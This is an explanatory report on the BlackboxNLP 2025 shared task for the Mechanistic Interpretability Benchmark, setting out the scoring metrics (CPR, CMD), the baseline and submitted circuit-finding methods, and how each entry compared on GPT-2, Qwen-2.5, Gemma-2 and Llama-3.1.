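# The BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: Entries, Results and Lessons

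## The benchmark and what it had shown before the contest

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task was an open contest for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a given behaviour. It ran from May to November 2025, and the organizers scored entries on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released that April. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks that process language, held its eighth edition in 2025.

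Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer such networks. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers in a language model, but nobody writes down the procedure they carry out. Researchers look for the components that handle one narrow task, then try to work out what each does. In the most studied case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, picks the right name to end a sentence. The explanation involves 26 attention heads (components that carry information from one word position to another), grouped into seven classes.

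Work like that takes a lot of effort, so later researchers automated the search. They then had several algorithms and no agreed way to rank them, partly because everyone tested circuits differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier works on six choices of experimental set-up, such as which value to substitute for a component's output when switching it off. No two of the seven matched on all six choices. Small, reasonable-looking changes in set-up often gave the same circuit a very different score.

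Researchers also commonly judged a circuit by how much it overlapped with one that people had already found by hand. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) showed in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that this measure can be badly misleading. They took the smallest circuit from one popular algorithm that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit for the name task, and found that it reproduced 0% of the model's performance.

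*MIB*, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, fixed the tasks, models, data and scoring rules in advance. It split the field's methods into two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

### Circuits and activation patching

All the models in MIB are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads and an MLP, a small network that processes each word position separately. Each of these components receives the sum of the outputs of the components before it. One can therefore draw the model as a graph in which the nodes are components and each edge carries one component's output to a later component's input. The graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges meant to account for the model's behaviour on one task.

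In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the indirect object, "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Sally", the sentence no longer gives any reason to predict "Mary" over "John". The altered sentence is a counterfactual input, a paired prompt that differs from the original in one detail.

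Activation patching uses the pair to test cause and effect. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence but overwrites a chosen internal activation with its value from the run on the counterfactual sentence. If the preference for "Mary" shrinks, that activation mattered. Patching a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas patching an edge changes what a single component receives.

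To test a whole circuit, one patches every edge outside it. Write $z_u$ for the output of component $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ for its output on the counterfactual input, and let $i_{uv}$ be 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. Component $v$ then receives

$$\sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right].$$

A circuit that includes every edge is equivalent to the ordinary model run on the original sentence, and one that includes no edges is equivalent to the model run on the counterfactual sentence. A good circuit preserves the model's behaviour on the original sentence even though most of the edges carry information from the counterfactual one.

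### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the organizers' account of the contest, give the benchmark's measure of success as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every edge patched. $m$ is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for two candidate answers, and $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.80 for GPT-2 small on their version of IOI and 0.03 on the counterfactual sentences. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.20 would have a faithfulness of (3.20 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or about 0.84.

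Faithfulness, $f$, scores a single circuit, but a method can produce circuits of any size. MIB therefore takes nine circuits from each method, containing at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the model's edges, and plots faithfulness against size. The full model is the tenth point, where $f$ is 1 by definition. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, so 0 is best.

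If a method's circuits do nothing, $f$ stays at 0 up to half the edges and then climbs to 1 at the full model. Joining the points with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule) leaves a triangle half a unit wide and one unit high under the curve, so CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75. The published CMD for randomly chosen circuits in GPT-2 on IOI is also exactly 0.75, so a CPR of 0.25 is the baseline for an uninformative method.

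The same arithmetic gives the weight of each circuit size in the final area:

| Share of edges | Edges in GPT-2 small (approx.) | Weight in the area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2% | 65 | 0.002 |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 325 | 0.0075 |
| 2% | 650 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 1,625 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 0.075 |
| 20% | 6,498 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 16,245 | 0.4 |
| 100% (full model) | 32,491 | 0.25 |

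Seven of the nine circuits have 10% of the edges or fewer, and together they span only a tenth of the axis. The largest circuit, with some sixteen thousand edges, has 800 times the weight of the smallest. CMD therefore gives little weight to the small circuits that a person has some hope of understanding. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits of this kind, with 1 to 2% of the edges and at least 85% of performance recovered. Yet a method whose circuits were useless up to 2% and perfect from 5% onwards would have a CMD of 0.034, close to the 0.03 that good baselines score on GPT-2 and IOI.

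CPR can exceed 1 because some components work against the right answer. In IOI, some attention heads reduce the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names, so a circuit that omits them has a larger difference in favor of "Mary" than the full model does. With the figures above, a circuit with a logit difference of 7.57 has a faithfulness of 2. That is excellent for CPR, but the circuit represents the model poorly because it lacks parts that shape the model's behavior.

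The published scores support this. On IOI with GPT-2, the baseline EAP-IG-inputs, which the next part explains, has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. These scores must come from different selections of edges, because a curve with an area of 1.85 under it must be at least 0.85 away from the line at 1 on average. According to Hanna and colleagues, picking the edges with the highest signed scores gives a better-performing circuit, while picking by absolute size keeps the edges that matter because they harm performance. Arad and colleagues accordingly recommend CPR for finding a circuit that does the task well, and CMD for explaining the model's whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

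### How the baseline methods score edges

Most circuit-finding methods score every edge by importance and keep the highest-scoring ones. The direct way to get the scores is edge activation patching, which for each edge patches that edge alone, runs the model, and records the change in the logit difference. This takes one forward pass per edge, or more than thirty thousand passes for each sentence pair in GPT-2 small.

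Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treated the logit difference as if it changed in a straight line with each activation. The score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is then the change in activation times a gradient,

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $L$ is the logit difference with its sign flipped and $\nabla_v L$ is the rate at which $L$ changes with the input to $v$. One forward pass on each sentence and one backward pass yield the scores of all edges at once.

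Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with exact patching on a task about completing Python documentation. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimated effects were about twice their true size. EAP still recovered the hand-made circuits better than the leading earlier algorithm on two of three tasks, using a small fraction of the computation.

A straight-line estimate fails worst where the gradient happens to be flat at the original input although the output would change a good deal further along. Hanna and colleagues ran into this with subject–verb agreement, where EAP underrated the crucial edge from the word embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words) to the first MLP. Its circuits were completely unfaithful until they held 1,000 edges. Their remedy borrows a technique called integrated gradients. Instead of one gradient, EAP-IG-inputs averages several, taken at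 points along the line between the embeddings of the counterfactual sentence and those of the original:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{j}{k}(x - x')\right).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two sentences' embeddings. Five steps were enough, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP, but it still needs very little compute.

EAP-IG-activations blends the two runs deeper in the model, at the components' outputs. Changing a component in an early layer alters the components in later layers, so components in different layers cannot share a run. The procedure must therefore handle one layer at a time, and the computation it needs grows with the model's depth. In experiments by Hanna and colleagues, the two versions did about equally well despite the extra computation.

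### Tasks, models and hidden test data

MIB's two tracks share four tasks, and the causal-variable track adds a fifth, RAVEL. The benchmark includes IOI and arithmetic because interpretability researchers had studied them heavily, and the two multiple-choice tasks because they had been studied less.

| Task | What the model must do | Training | Validation | Test (public / private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
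| IOI | Supply the indirect object's name | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to two digits | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Subtraction | Subtract such numbers | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| MCQA | Answer "A box is brown. What color is a box?" from four options | 110 | 50 | 50 / 50 |
| ARC (Easy) | Answer grade-school science questions | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 / 1,188 |
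| ARC (Challenge) | The same, with harder questions | 1,119 | 299 | 586 / 586 |
| RAVEL | Give a city's country, continent or language | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 |

MCQA is tiny by comparison, with only fifty test questions, so chance can affect the results a lot. Because the prompt contains the answer, the task isolates the skill of matching an answer to its letter.

The four models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly, which leaves eleven model–task pairs in the published circuit tables. Contestants could download the public test set and try their methods on it as often as they liked. The organizers kept the private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that appear in neither the training data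 nor the public test set, so a method overfitted to particular names would score worse on it.

### What the baselines had shown

For circuits, EAP-IG-inputs came out best overall. Averaging the organizers' published figures across the eleven pairs shows where its advantage lies:

| Method | Cost | Mean CMD (lower is better) | Mean CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Two forward passes, one backward | 0.075 | 0.93 |
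| EAP-IG-inputs | About five times EAP | 0.068 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG-activations | Grows with the number of layers | 0.095 | 1.30 |

EAP-IG-inputs has a large lead over plain EAP on CPR and a slight one on CMD. The benchmark's creators had enough compute to run exact patching on only three model-task pairs. It beat EAP-IG-inputs on CPR for GPT-2 and IOI (2.30 against 1.85) but lost to it on both pairs with Qwen-2.5, so its scores are not an upper limit for other methods. It may have lost because patching edges one at a time ignores how they act together.

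Mueller and colleagues also found that scoring edges with counterfactual activations worked better than the usual alternatives, such as average activations. With averages, the CMD of EAP for GPT-2 on IOI rises from 0.03 to 0.29. Some of that gap comes from the evaluation method, because MIB also uses counterfactual activations to test the finished circuits.

Circuits made of whole nodes did poorly on CMD. MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so a node-based method uses up its edge allowance quickly and has to include useless edges along with useful ones. Results on CPR were more mixed. With Llama-3.1, node scoring with integrated gradients reached only 0.42 on IOI, compared with 2.08 for EAP-IG-inputs, but on MCQA it reached 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs.

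The highest achievable faithfulness is unknown, so the benchmark adds a check against a right answer. It uses a small extra model trained to contain a specified circuit and measures how well each method ranks that circuit's edges above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, plain EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.71, with random scoring at 0.44. EAP-IG-inputs, which had the best average on the real models, was the weakest of the three at recovering the known circuit. One artificial model is too little evidence to overturn the ranking, but the result is a reason not to equate a good CMD with having found the true mechanism.

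In the causal variable track, the strongest baseline was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of a model's hidden vector so that a few directions carry the chosen variable. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a hidden vector as a long list of features, few of them active at a time, with each feature meant to stand for something a person would recognize. Their features were no better for locating a variable than neurons, the individual entries of the original vector. Mueller and colleagues name one exception, the variable for a city's continent in Gemma-2.

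### The contest

BlackboxNLP published its call for entries, *Shared Task* (2025), on 14 May 2025. Teams had eleven weeks to submit results, which were due on 1 August, and another week to submit a technical report of at most four pages. The workshop met on 10 November. BlackboxNLP (2025) had announced it as part of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, in Suzhou, China.

Teams in the circuit track submitted either nine circuits or an importance score for every edge or node, from which the organizers built the nine circuits. Teams in the other track submitted a trained featurizer (an invertible map from the hidden vector to new coordinates), its inverse, and the positions of the features that were supposed to hold the variable. Each team could submit twice a week to a public leaderboard, where the organizers ran the private test.

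Entrants did not have to cover the whole benchmark. The call required at least two models, and *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of the circuit entries, lists three mandatory pairs: GPT-2 on IOI, Qwen-2.5 on IOI and Qwen-2.5 on MCQA. These involve the two smallest models, and the MCQA pair uses the fifty-question test.

Four teams took part with ten methods. Three of them entered eight methods for circuits, and one entered two for causal variables. The teams overlapped with each other and with the organizers. Eight of the nine authors on the causal variable team also belonged to the circuit team of Mondorf and colleagues, and two of the organizers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, co-authored another circuit entry.

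## How the circuit entries worked

Finding a circuit usually takes two stages. A method first scores every edge by its importance to the task, then uses the scores to select edges for a circuit of a given size. A team at LMU Munich combined the scores of several existing methods. A team at the Technion kept the usual scoring method and worked on how edges are selected. The third team, at the Politecnico di Milano, scored whole routes through the model and then converted those scores into edge scores.

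The simplest way to select a circuit is to keep the highest-scoring edges, but these may not contain an unbroken path from input to output. A greedy search avoids this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already included. Mueller and colleagues used the simpler method for most of MIB's baselines, because the greedy search made a real difference for only one method. They ranked edges by signed score when computing CPR and by absolute score when computing CMD.

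### Ensembles of scores

Mondorf and colleagues, the Munich team, suspected that different methods favour different parts of a model, so combining them would be more reliable than using any one alone. Their parallel ensemble runs EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations and gives each edge the mean of its three scores. They also tried a weighted mean, the maximum (which roughly means keeping an edge if any method scores it highly) and the minimum (keeping it only if all three do), but the plain mean worked best. They did not rescale the scores first, reasoning that all three methods approximate the same quantity, the effect of patching that edge.

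The three methods can find quite different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran them on a small Llama model with a task that involves completing a span of years with a later year. The circuits had between 16 and 23 edges and the same error rate. Méloux and colleagues measured each circuit's overlap with a reference circuit by dividing the number of shared edges by the number of edges in at least one of the two. The overlap was 0.57 for EAP-IG-inputs, 0.42 for EAP and only 0.10 for EAP-IG-activations. Averaging the methods therefore combines quite different results, whether the differences are noise or complementary information.

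The sequential ensemble uses the results of a fast method as the starting point for a slower one, edge pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Edge pruning gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and trains all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed. The mask value replaces the 0 or 1 in the formula for testing a circuit, so an edge can be partly included. Training pushes the masked model's predictions towards those of the full model, while a penalty pushes most masks towards 0. Because the masks train together, the value of one edge depends on which others are present, which EAP does not account for. On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method needed for the same faithfulness.

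Mondorf and colleagues started edge pruning from estimates of each edge's importance, which the method normally does not use. They ranked the absolute EAP-IG-inputs scores within each layer and turned the ranks into initial probabilities of keeping each edge. They set the average probability to 10% for GPT-2 and 5% for Qwen-2.5, then trained the masks for 1,000 steps.

A mask value has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an edge helps or hurts the right answer. The team could recover the signs by copying them from the original EAP-IG-inputs scores, or by using a gradient method, which computes how a measure of the circuit's output changes as each mask value changes. The paper describes the submitted entry as using the gradient method, but its table of final settings lists that method only for GPT-2. For both Qwen-2.5 pairs, the signs came from EAP-IG-inputs, so pruning changed only the sizes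 of the scores.

Mondorf and colleagues published no comparison with edge pruning without the head start, so it is hard to say how much the head start contributed. Some outside evidence comes from *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025), which tested a very similar method. On IOI with GPT-2 small, the combined method took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for ordinary edge pruning, but the circuit's logit difference was slightly lower (3.42 compared with 3.48). EAP alone took 4 seconds and reached 3.13. The combined method also kept a group of attention heads that stop the model from repeating the subject's name. EAP alone lost some of these heads because each has only a small effect individually.

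The Munich team chose its training settings by minimizing CMD minus CPR on the validation data. CPR typically differs between methods by tenths and CMD by hundredths, so this search mostly favored settings with high CPR.

The hybrid ensemble is the plain mean of all four sets of scores, three from the EAP family and one from the warm-started pruning. The pruning scores are signed mask values between −1 and 1, while an EAP score estimates a change in the logit difference, which is probably tiny for most of the tens of thousands of edges. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that raw mask values are not comparable with EAP scores, but the only remedy they describe is restoring the signs. The pruning scores may therefore have much more than a quarter of the influence on the mean.

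They also tried adding information flow routes, a method that uses no counterfactual and scores an edge by how closely the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. Its scores for the edges entering a component add up to 1, so the team had to normalize the other methods' scores in the same way and use greedy search. The results were clearly worse than those of EAP-IG-inputs, and the team dropped the method.

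### Filtering and selecting edges

*Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) presents three changes that start from EAP-IG scores and can work separately or together.

The first change filters out edges with unstable scores. When the Technion team computed the scores on ten samples of the training data, 9.1% of edges for GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on MCQA had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. Both figures exclude edges with an average score of practically zero. An edge whose score changes sign may have no dependable effect on the task, so its score could be mostly noise.

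To find such edges, the team used bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the training data with replacement, each as large as the original. With $\tau$ datasets, an edge gets $\tau$ scores, with mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The team then computed the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

and kept the edge only if the whole interval lay beyond a fixed threshold, on the side given by the sign of $\mu_e$. The mean became the edge's new score. Take $\tau = 10$, a mean of 0.02 and a threshold of zero. If the standard deviation is 0.04, the interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.045 and the edge goes. If it is 0.025, the interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.035 and the edge stays.

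This test is lenient. The spread of bootstrap scores already estimates the uncertainty of the average over the dataset, so the usual interval would not divide by $\sqrt{\tau}$. In the second example, the edge passes even though roughly one resample in five would give it a negative score. The filter also becomes more lenient as the number of resamples grows.

Independent work supports the idea that edge scores are noisy. Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect varied between inputs by about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. These results don't show that deleting the noisiest edges gives a better circuit.

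Ranking edges by absolute score can fill a circuit with edges that work against the right answer. The positive-negative ratio (PNR) addresses this by reserving a share of the places for edges with positive scores. Suppose a circuit has room for 10 edges, and the candidates have scores of 14, 10, 6, 4, 2, 1, −3, −5, −7, −8, −9 and −12. Ranking by absolute score selects four positive edges and six negative ones. With a ratio of 0.6, the edges with the six highest positive scores go in first (14, 10, 6, 4, 2 and 1), followed by the four remaining edges with the largest absolute scores (−12, −9, −8 and −7). The edges scoring 2 and 1 replace those scoring −5 and −3.

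The last change replaces greedy search with an integer linear program (ILP), a standard way of finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under fixed rules. A greedy search can miss a strong edge because the only way to reach it is through a weak one, while an ILP considers the whole circuit at once. Let $x_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ is in the circuit and 0 if not, let $a(e)$ be its score, and let $k$ be the maximum number of edges. The program solves

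$$\max \sum_e a(e)\, x_e \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_e x_e \le k,$$

with these further rules:

- The circuit includes the model's input and output.
- An edge can be in the circuit only if the components at both ends are.
- Every included component except the input has a selected edge coming in, and every one except the output has a selected edge going out.
- When the ratio is in use, at least PNR × $k$ of the selected edges have positive scores.

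The ILP was much better than greedy search at maximizing the total score, but its circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues took this as a sign that EAP-IG scores differ from the edges' true importance. The objective also assumes that the effects of edges add up, so a circuit with a higher total score need not be more faithful. Solving time grows quickly with the number of edges, and the team limited its own experiments to six model–task pairs, none of them with Llama-3.1.

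### Did removing unstable edges help?

The Technion team tested its changes on the validation data, separately and in combination. These are the most informative of its results:

| Metric | Selection | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Gemma-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, MCQA | Gemma-2, MCQA | Gemma-2, ARC (Easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMD (lower is better) | Greedy | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.140 | 0.123 | 0.042 |
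| | Bootstrapping | 0.097 | 0.285 | 0.035 | 0.326 | 0.091 | 0.049 |
| | PNR | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.061 | 0.148 | 0.106 | 0.055 |
| | ILP | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| | ILP + PNR | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.048 |
| | All three | 0.089 | 0.273 | 0.030 | 0.258 | 0.088 | 0.043 |
| CPR (higher is better) | Greedy | 2.93 | 2.26 | 5.44 | 1.24 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| | Bootstrapping | 3.19 | 2.62 | 5.61 | 1.25 | 1.91 | 1.98 |
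| | ILP | 2.92 | 2.19 | 5.35 | 1.38 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| | ILP + bootstrapping | 3.18 | 2.59 | 5.44 | 1.35 | 1.93 | 2.01 |

Bootstrapping alone with 10 resamples improved CPR in all six pairs. With 5 or 15 resamples, it improved CPR in five of the six. The MCQA results for Qwen-2.5 are uncertain because the validation set has fifty questions and CPR fell from 1.39 with 5 resamples to 1.08 with 15. The gains on IOI are larger and more consistent.

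The filter worsened CMD in four of the six pairs. On IOI with Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. The filter improved CMD only for Gemma-2, on IOI and MCQA.

The organizers, Arad and colleagues, noted the team's strong CMD scores and suggested that removing components with inconsistent effects, together with mixing positive and high-magnitude edges, may have a "regularizing effect" that makes the circuit behave more like the whole model. Their conclusions recommend filtering out unstable components. The validation scores support that recommendation for CPR but mostly contradict it for CMD. Mixing the two kinds of edges did better. It roughly halved CMD for GPT-2 on IOI when added to greedy search, although it helped in only three of the six pairs.

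For CMD, the team chose the ILP with the ratio but without the bootstrapping filter. For CPR, it chose the ILP with bootstrapping. The findings report lists a single entry, "ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping", in the tables for both metrics. That entry has a CMD of 0.01 on IOI with Qwen-2.5, whereas all three changes together produced 0.273 in validation. The row therefore most likely merges two submissions, and its name wrongly suggests that the filter contributed to the CMD result.

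One change can improve CPR and ruin CMD because CPR rewards a circuit that overshoots the full model, while CMD penalizes it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares a new method with a rival called MAttr on twelve model–task pairs. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model, but its values of 1 − CMD added up to only 1.0, against 9.1 for the new method. The Technion filter may work similarly. Edges with weak or variable effects could help keep the model near its normal behaviour, and removing them would let the circuit drift away from it.

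The ILP contributed little. For CPR, bootstrapping had a slightly higher average with greedy search than with the ILP. For CMD, adding the ratio to the ILP made no difference in four of the six pairs. In the team's test of different ratios, any ratio from 0.6 to 0.9 gave exactly the same CMD as the ILP without a ratio, while lower ratios often changed it. A minimum share cannot work like that, because a circuit with at least 90% positive edges also satisfies a minimum of 30%. Perhaps the code applied the rule differently from the description, or fell back on the plain ILP when it could not satisfy the stricter ratios.

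Another way to deal with unstable scores is to improve the scoring itself. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how EAP-IG combines its gradients. Instead of multiplying an average gradient by the activation's total change, they multiply the gradient at each step between the two inputs by the change during that step, then add up the products:

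$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\left(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\right).$$

Here $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$ of $K$, and $M$ measures the model's answer. With this method, circuits from different samples of 1,000 examples overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more, at similar faithfulness. The method reduces the instability without discarding any edges.

### Scoring whole paths

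Patching an edge between two components changes the second component's output, and that change spreads to everything after it. The edge's score therefore mixes the effects of many routes. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) set out to measure one route at a time with Isolating Path Effects (IPE), which considers paths that run from the input embeddings to the output.

Take a path from $a$ through $b$ and $c$ to the output. Write $x_b$ for the ordinary input to $b$ and $f_b$ for the function $b$ computes, and likewise for the others. With $x'_a$ as the counterfactual input to $a$, the calculation is

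$$\Delta m_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a),$$
$$\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b),$$
$$\Delta m_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta m_b) - f_c(x_c).$$

Each line gives the change in one component's output when its input changes only through the previous component on the path. Everything off the path keeps its normal value. Adding $\Delta m_c$ to the model's final hidden vector gives the output without this path's normal contribution. Only the components on the path have to run again, so each calculation takes little compute. A second version starts with $\Delta m_a = -f_a(x_a)$, which removes the path's contribution instead of replacing it.

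The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the size of the model, so the team could not test them all. Its search starts at the output and works backwards. At each step it extends a partial path by every component that could come before it, measures the effect of each extension, and drops those below a threshold. A path is complete when it reaches the embeddings. In the counterfactual version, the measure is

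$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(t') - P(t')}{P(t')} + \frac{P(t) - P^*(t)}{P^*(t)}\right),$$

where $t$ is the original answer, $t'$ is the counterfactual one, and $P$ and $P^*$ are their probabilities before and after the change. A path scores highly if replacing it makes the counterfactual answer more likely and the original answer less likely.

The search can miss strong paths because it assumes, sometimes wrongly, that a complete path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. A partial path combines many complete ones, and if some help the right answer and others hurt it, the partial path's effect can fall below the threshold even though one of the complete paths has a strong effect. Brunello and colleagues also tried searching forwards with a gradient approximation, but it performed badly in the early layers, where mistakes matter most.

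MIB evaluates sets of edges, so the team had to convert its path scores into edge scores. Each edge's score is the sum of the scores of all the paths it belongs to. This favours edges that many paths share and loses the information about which edges belong together. The sum can also be misleading. Suppose a component outputs only the part of its input above 4, and its input is 5, with two earlier components supplying 2 each. Removing either contribution lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, but the two path scores add up to 2.

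Edges that appear on no discovered path get no score, which is a problem because the benchmark asks for circuits with up to half of a model's edges. Lowering the threshold brings in more edges, but the computation required grows exponentially. Brunello and colleagues consider the current version of their method unsuitable for much larger models, and they suspect that their search already covered too little of Qwen-2.5, which has more layers than GPT-2.

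They also compared their results for GPT-2 small with the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. With a threshold of 0.0001, the search recovered 97.5% of that circuit's nodes and 47.6% of its edges. High node recovery is limited evidence of a good circuit, because a search that kept every node would score 100%, and a high overlap does not guarantee a faithful circuit. In the Milan team's tests, replacing paths with counterfactual versions instead of removing them greatly improved CPR and CMD on GPT-2, but only slightly improved recovery of the known circuit.

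## Which circuit entries beat the baselines

Arad and colleagues published test scores for five circuit methods: the three Munich ensembles, one row for the Technion team and the counterfactual version of IPE. Only three model–task pairs have results from all three teams. In the table below, "best baseline" is the best baseline score in the findings report, so the baseline method can differ between columns. The CPR scores for random circuits come from Brunello and colleagues.

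| Method | GPT-2, IOI: CPR | CMD | Qwen-2.5, IOI: CPR | CMD | Qwen-2.5, MCQA: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Best baseline | 2.30 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.05 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 0.02 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 0.03 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
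| Technion | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| IPE (counterfactual) | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

On IOI with GPT-2, the hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR. Both it and the sequential ensemble beat exact edge patching, the best baseline, and IPE scores just below that baseline. The Technion entry barely beats EAP-IG-inputs, the method it builds on (1.89 against 1.85). Three entries have a CMD of 0.02, while the best baselines in the organizers' table have 0.03. However, that table omits exact patching, which Brunello and colleagues report at 0.02, so the three entries only tie with it.

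On IOI with Qwen-2.5, the hybrid and parallel ensembles tie for the best CPR, well above the 1.63 that both versions of EAP-IG score. The Technion entry and EAP-IG-activations tie for the best CMD of the five.

The hybrid's lead in CPR on MCQA is only 0.03, although it also has the best CMD there. The parallel ensemble did badly on this pair. It averages the scores of EAP-IG-inputs (CPR 1.16), EAP (0.85) and EAP-IG-activations (0.77), and its own CPR of 0.79 is close to the weakest of the three.

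IPE did well on GPT-2 and failed on Qwen-2.5, where its CPR on IOI was hardly better than random circuits'. On GPT-2, the version that removes paths reached a CPR of only 0.72, against 2.24 for the version that replaces them with counterfactual ones. Brunello and colleagues had expected a gap, because MIB tests circuits with counterfactual inputs. On Qwen-2.5 the choice made little difference, and removal was slightly ahead on CPR (0.42 against 0.35 on IOI, and 0.47 against 0.45 on MCQA).

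The removal version's CPR and CMD add up to 1 on all three pairs, which happens when the same circuits produce both scores and never exceed the full model's performance. Its poor scores therefore come from circuits that recover too little of that performance. This fits the team's explanation that the search found too few edges in Qwen-2.5.

The Technion team was the only one with results on larger models:

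| Pair | Technion CPR | Best baseline CPR | Technion CMD | Best baseline CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, IOI | 3.01 | 3.20 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 1.70 | 1.71 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2, ARC (Easy) | 1.63 | 1.70 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1, IOI | 2.39 | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1, arithmetic | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1, MCQA | 1.22 | 1.87 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The entry leads on CPR for Llama-3.1 on IOI and arithmetic. Across its nine model-task pairs, it beats the best listed baseline on three for CPR and two for CMD, and ties it on two more for CMD. It has a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs on seven of the nine pairs.

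The entry's one outright failure is its CMD of 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on MCQA. Circuits that failed completely with up to 10% of the edges and worked perfectly with 20% or more would score only about 0.15, so the large circuits were probably far off too. The team's paper has no experiments with Llama-3.1 that could explain this.

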